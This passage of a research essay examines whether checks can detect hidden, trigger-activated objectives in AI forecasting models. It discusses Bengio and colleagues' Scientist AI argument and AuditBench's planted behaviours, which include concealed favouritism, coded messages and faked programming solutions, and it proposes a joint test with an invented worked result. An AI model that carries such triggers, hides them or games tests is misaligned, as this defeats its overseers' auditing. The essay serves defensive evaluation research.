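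The case for a small C_bad is that training never rewards a Predictor for what its answers bring about. This excludes both reinforcement learning on real-world outcomes and choosing between saved versions of the Predictor by their accuracy in use. Records of what happened after release can be used only as ordinary data in a later training run. Dangerous Predictors could then become more common only if something that does affect training, such as the size of the gradients, happened to correlate with being dangerous.

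The case for a small R_shell is that serious harm takes many coordinated errors. To harm many healthy users, a chatbot must influence each of them over a long period, and the guardrail must misjudge turn after turn as safe. Bengio and colleagues imagine 100 critical turns with each of 100 users, and suppose that 1 per cent of the Predictors in a band make any given error. If the errors were independent, the share of Predictors making all 10,000 would be 0.01¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They give this figure to illustrate scale, and their theorem does not assume independence.

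The theorem does not cover misuse, or harms that even the exact posterior would fail to predict because the data contain too little about them. It also assumes that the guardrail would keep the total risk within A_safe if the Predictor were perfect. This assumption is needed because many answers that each add an acceptable amount of risk could still add up to too much.

### Tests of the argument

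Bengio and colleagues propose several tests but report no experiment on a Predictor. Some of the tests concern language. The training data record most text as something a person said, not as a fact, and the Predictor has to learn the difference. A tester can ask it whether a claim is true and, separately, whether a certain person would assert it. The tester can also compare its answers across paraphrases and translations, and check that its probabilities are consistent when claims contradict or imply each other.

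These coherence checks would be convenient for a system that makes no choices, but the imagined forecaster could pass them. For example, if it lowers the probability of a recall from 12 to 3 per cent and raises the probability of no recall from 88 to 97 per cent, the two still add up to 100.

A tester could also fine-tune an existing language model with the Scientist AI objective and data, then see whether it becomes safer and reasons more accurately. The Predictor would not start from such a model, so the results would be indirect evidence about the design.

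To challenge the claim about R_shell, a tester would train many Predictors from different random starting points and search for dangerous ones within narrow bands of loss, especially those where training tends to end up. Finding many would refute the claim, but Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that finding none would not confirm it. For C_bad, she would compare Predictors with similar losses and check whether she could use their gradients, or other quantities available to the training process, to predict which ones belong to a stand-in for the dangerous set. If she could, training might favour that set by accident.

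A search for dangerous Predictors is itself a set of goal-detection checks, so the source of its prompts matters too. Suppose a tester trains 40 Predictors and her checks flag none. If the checks never missed, the 95 per cent upper bound on the share of dangerous Predictors would be about 7 per cent. If every check missed the same 55 per cent of dangerous Predictors, the bound would be about 16 per cent. Both bounds are far above the tiny probabilities the argument suggests, and she can't calculate the second without knowing how often her checks fail together.

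### One cause behind many errors

A single trigger could produce all the errors that make up a harmful pattern. This is an objection to the argument for a small R_shell, which is based on the idea that many separate errors would have to occur together. The objection is an inference from the evidence on triggers, and Bengio and colleagues do not raise it in this form.

Suppose a Predictor has learned one feature that lowers its estimates of harm whenever a query mentions a certain product. It then makes the same error on every query about that product. In the chatbot example, all 10,000 critical queries might mention the chatbot by name. If one Predictor in a million had such a feature for the chatbot, at least one in a million would make all 10,000 errors, no matter how small a number we get by multiplying the separate error rates. Eckhardt and Lee's coins fail together for the same reason,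 but the gap between that number and the actual rate of joint failure is far larger here.

An error with a rare trigger might also barely raise the training loss, which is an average over training queries. If one query in 100,000 contains the trigger, and the error adds 2 units of loss to each such query, the average rises by only 0.00002. The Predictor would probably stay in the same band as Predictors without the error. Bengio and colleagues do require training to give real weight to questions about harm, but this helps only if the trigger is common among those questions.

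Their appendix partly accounts for this problem. It estimates that dangerous Predictors are rare because Predictors with similar losses can differ in a very large number of ways, but it notes that this estimate can collapse if the harmful errors lie in directions where Predictors vary widely with little change in loss. A feature with a rare trigger may be such a direction.

Bengio and colleagues reply that nothing in training selects such a pattern. They consider one case with a single cause, a Predictor that gives too much weight to the hypothesis that a hidden malicious agent explains its data. This Predictor would still have to keep its loss low while making the errors the pattern requires, and training could concentrate on such Predictors only if the quantities it responds to happened to indicate where they were. They add that a misreading of language that helped to bring about H would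 tend to conflict with the consistency that training requires between paraphrases and implications. One could also argue in their favour that an accidental trigger might raise estimates of harm instead of lowering them, in which case the guardrail would only withhold more answers.

This is a good answer to the fear that training would push steadily towards a harmful Predictor. It is a weaker answer to the possibility of an accident, because a shared feature requires only one accident, not 10,000. The models that Dubiński and colleagues trained on poisoned recipes suggest how one might happen. Their training data were fixed, and nothing rewarded them for the effects of their advice to bored travellers, yet a mention of fishing changed that advice. However, those models learned by imitating harmful text. The Scientist AI design tries to avoid imitation by treating text as claims, so the result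 gives no estimate of C_bad for a Predictor. The argument may still be right, but the figure of 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰ can't be used to estimate the risk from triggers, which has to be measured in some other way.

### What AuditBench measured

Sheshadri and colleagues came fairly close to a joint test when they built AuditBench and ran many tools on the same models, but they used chatbots and did not report joint misses. So perhaps no one has yet run a joint test of several checks on a Predictor, although the absence of one from these two papers doesn't show that.

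They planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, using either example conversations or documents that described the behaviour. They then trained each model to conceal its behaviour, using either a weaker or a stronger method, producing 56 models. An investigating agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5 audited every model 16 times in each of 13 set-ups. It could always chat with the model, and 12 of the set-ups gave it an extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, the agent made ten guesses, and the audit succeeded if any was right.

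| Extra tool | Successful audits |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Writing the start of the model's answer, sampling the user's messages or continuing plain text | 34.5–35.0% |
| The same three, with a second model writing many varied prompts | 51.6%, 53.2% and 58.0% |
| Summaries of conversations by Petri, the automated auditor | 30.9% |
| Changing the activations to make answers more honest | 22.3% |

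The improvement came from the second model, which supplied 20 or 100 varied inputs at a time. Most of the improvement was on models that had learned from documents. On models that had learned from conversations and had the stronger concealment training, success averaged 22.2 per cent across the set-ups. No tool beat plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points on these models, and nine of the 12 did worse than plain chat.

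The five tools that use activations raised average success from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on the easiest group, but lowered it by three or four points on models with the stronger concealment training.

Tools that produced good evidence often failed to help the agent. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap. In two-thirds of the audits that offered plain text completion, the agent never used it. In audits where it read Petri's summaries, it questioned the model only about a third as often as usual, and in half of those audits it used its questions to test ideas from Petri. In another case, the hidden behaviour was to fake solutions to impossible competitive programming problems. Sparse autoencoder features pointed to competitive programming problems, but the agent responded with general questions about puzzles and coding.

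An objective can therefore go unrecognised at the last step, when somebody reads the results. A joint test should score the final verdict of the person or program that will read the results in practice, because scoring the tool's output alone would overstate how well the check works.

Several of the 14 behaviours have fairly narrow triggers, though none depends on an arbitrary string. The clearest case is the favouritism towards Anthropic's researchers described earlier. In another, the model inserts coded messages about AI welfare only when its task appears to be generating synthetic data. Others depend on a topic or task. For example, a preference for Russia's interests appears in policy discussions, and another behaviour appears when the model writes reward functions. Sheshadri and colleagues note that ordinary prompting often failed to bring out the favouritism, the coded messages or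 the pro-Russia preference at all.

The tools differed sharply in how much they helped the agent find behaviours with such triggers. None of the internal tools helped to find that favouritism. Another tool had the model write users' messages, in varied contexts supplied by a second model. With it, the agent found the favouritism in 15 of 16 audits of one model and 14 of 16 of another, because the models invented users who worked for Anthropic. An internal tool did better on a model that criticised specific AI legislation. With chat alone, the agent found this behaviour in one of 16 audits, and adding autoencoder features from 50 general prompts raised this to eight. The features concerned regulation and governance, so the agent knew what to ask about. This model had learned its behaviour from documents, which generally made behaviours easier to find.

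Readers can't count joint misses from these results. The set-ups are not separate checks, since all of them include chat, and three of the internal tools read the same 50 prompts. What a reader can do is estimate how often two set-ups would both fail, using miss rates for each behaviour as Littlewood and colleagues did for software faults. Sheshadri and colleagues give the figures in words for two behaviours:

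| Behaviour | Missed with chat alone | Missed with Petri's summaries | Expected joint miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeing with users who are wrong | 47 of 64 audits | 23 of 64 | 26.4% |
| Withholding information that might harm animals | 4 of 64 | 27 of 64 | 2.6% |
| Average | 39.8% | 39.1% | 14.5% |

Multiplying the two averages would give 15.6 per cent, so the two set-ups complement each other slightly. But the researchers chose these behaviours to illustrate a contrast, and the calculation treats the four models with each behaviour as equally hard to audit. The calculation shows how somebody could use the full results and is not an estimate for all 56 models.

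AuditBench also gives no false alarm rate, because every model has a planted behaviour and the agent is told so. Models without one are also needed because a check might seem to find hidden behaviour when it has only found the effects of faulty training. When Sheshadri and colleagues first built the AuditBench models, a mistake in the data for the stronger concealment training taught some models to write the user's next message after their own answer. This appeared in about a fifth of sampled transcripts, almost all from models with that training. The researchers corrected the data, retrained the models and repeated the experiments.

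### A joint test under four conditions

A direct test needs predictors with planted objectives and clean predictors for comparison. Testers without a full Predictor could begin with language models fine-tuned to return probabilities. Like the imagined forecaster, each model with a planted objective would lower its estimates of harm for one party when a trigger is present. The triggers should be of several kinds, such as fixed strings, topics, formats and two-part situations.

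Some of the planted models should come closer to having a goal than a trained reflex does. A tester could train them to lower the estimate only when the query states that the software will release the answer, so that the model's output depends on whether that output could have an effect. The wording would be natural because the guardrail's queries already cover both release and non-release.

Each planted model needs a clean control with the same starting model, the same amount of training and the same prompts, including those with the trigger. The control differs only in that it learns honest answers. If a check flags both models, it is responding to the unusual text or the training rather than the objective.

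The testers should set the alarm thresholds beforehand, using models outside the test. Sheshadri and colleagues refined their tools on 12 of the 56 models, which is reasonable when building tools but could make the miss rates look too low in a test like this one. Whoever runs the checks shouldn't know which models are clean.

The testers then run all the checks on all the models under four conditions, with the same number of prompts each time.

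| Condition | Prompts for each check | Likely explanation if joint misses fall |
|---|---|---|
| Same prompts | One shared list of 2,000 from one source | (Starting point) |
| Fresh prompts | Its own 2,000 from that source | By chance, the shared list had few or no triggers |
| Different sources | Its own 2,000, spread over several sources | The first source rarely or never contains the trigger |
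| Trigger supplied | The shared list, with the trigger added to 200 prompts | The checks recognise the objective when they meet it |

The fourth condition, in which the inputs include the trigger, helps explain why the checks missed an objective. If every check misses a model under the first condition but one detects it under the fourth, the misses were due to the prompts, and the ways of varying inputs described earlier may help. If every check still misses it under the fourth, the assessor needs a different kind of check.

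Because the testers planted the triggers, they can also count the triggered prompts in each list. The count guards against misreading the fourth condition. A list with one triggered prompt and a list with none could both lead to a miss, and both misses might disappear with 200 triggered prompts, but only the second miss came from a list without the trigger.

### An invented result

All the numbers in this example are invented. The testers build 40 planted models, ten from each of the four families, and 40 clean controls. With the same prompts, the behavioural check misses 24 of the planted models, the coherence check misses 26 and the internal check misses 25. If the checks missed independently, the expected number of joint misses would be

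40 × (24/40) × (26/40) × (25/40) = 9.75.

The testers count 22 models that all the checks missed. If the checks missed models independently, the standard deviation would be about 2.7, so 22 is more than four standard deviations above the expected number. It is also close to the maximum possible, 24, because the checks can't all miss more models than the best one misses alone. The behavioural check finds 16 models, and the other two checks add only two more.

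| Condition | Models that all three checks miss |
|---|---|
| Same prompts | 22 of 40 |
| Fresh prompts | 20 of 40 |
| Different sources | 11 of 40 |
| Trigger supplied | 2 of 40 |

Supplying the trigger reduces the joint misses from 22 models to two. If those two were among the original 22, then 20 models went from missed to found and none went the other way. If the conditions made no difference, each change would be equally likely in either direction, and a result this lopsided would occur about two times in a million. Most of the joint misses therefore came from prompts with too few triggers or none, and only two came from failing to recognise an objective that was plainly active.

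The drop of two misses with fresh prompts could easily be luck. The drop from 20 to 11 with different sources is more convincing, since nine changes in one direction and none in the other would happen by chance about four times in 1,000. But more than half of the original misses remain, so the new sources probably still lack many of the triggers.

The joint miss rate for the shared prompts is 55 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval of roughly 40 to 69. The rate with the trigger supplied is 5 per cent, with an interval of about 1 to 17. The testers would need about 380 planted models to narrow the first interval to five points either way.

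These intervals are calculated as if the 40 models were independent trials, so they may be too narrow. If the ten models with string triggers differ only in the string, the checks may catch or miss all ten for the same reason, as with prompts built from one template. The testers should vary the training method, the starting model and the planted objective within each family.

An average can also hide large differences between families. Suppose the 22 joint misses consist of nine string triggers, seven two-part situations, four formats and two topics. The set of checks then looks useful for topics and nearly useless for strings. But with ten models in a family, two misses are compatible with a true miss rate of about 6 to 51 per cent, and nine with about 60 to 98 per cent.

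Results for the clean models, which serve as controls, also affect how to interpret the detections. Suppose that, in every condition, 4 of the 40 clean models are flagged by at least one check. The interval for that false alarm rate is about 4 to 23 per cent. If supplying the trigger had made the checks flag 30 of the clean models, the 38 detections among the planted models would have meant very little.

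To use these results on an unknown model, the assessor can extend the earlier formula to allow for false alarms. If π is her starting probability of a hidden objective, m the joint miss rate and f the false alarm rate, then after a set of clean results her probability is

πm / (πm + (1 − π)(1 − f)).

With π = 0.10, m = 0.55 and f = 0.10, this comes to 6.4 per cent. Multiplying the three separate miss rates would have given 2.9 per cent. Using the 5 per cent from the fourth condition would have given 0.6 per cent, but she can use that rate only if she knows that her prompts contain the trigger, and she doesn't know this. All three figures also assume that real objectives resemble the planted ones.

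The test measures how well the checks work. It does not estimate R_shell or C_bad, because the testers planted the dangerous patterns themselves. Researchers would need its joint miss rate to interpret a search through Predictors with no planted patterns, such as the 40 training runs discussed earlier.

### Wording the result

An assessor who reports that a Predictor "passed three tests for hidden goals" leaves out nearly everything a reader needs in order to judge the result. With the invented figures above, a better statement would be:

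We ran three checks on the Predictor. One compared its forecasts with outcomes, one looked for a pattern in its errors, and one examined its activations. All three used the same 2,000 questions, drawn at random from archive A, and none flagged it. We then tried the checks on 40 models with planted objectives, using questions from the same archive. All three missed 22 of these models (55 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval of 40 to 69), including nine of ten triggered by fixed strings, seven of ten by two-part situations, four of ten by formats and two of ten by topics. When we supplied the triggers, all three missed 2 of the 40. At least one check flagged 4 of 40 clean models. The Predictor's result is therefore evidence against an objective that these checks can recognise and that affects more than about 0.15 per cent of the questions in archive A. It is weak evidence about rarer triggers,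 and we have not tested questions from other sources.

The figure of 0.15 per cent comes from applying the rule of three to 2,000 independent questions, and it assumes that a check would detect the objective from a single triggered answer. If the trial showed that a check usually needs several triggered answers, the figure should be higher.

The assessor may not claim from this that the Predictor has no goals, or that three independent tests agree. She also may not present the 5 per cent miss rate with supplied triggers as the miss rate for her archive. She shouldn't give a probability that the Predictor has a hidden objective unless she also states the starting probability and the mix of triggers she assumed. The clean results don't confirm that C_bad × R_shell is small, since a Predictor with a rare trigger could have produced the same three reports.
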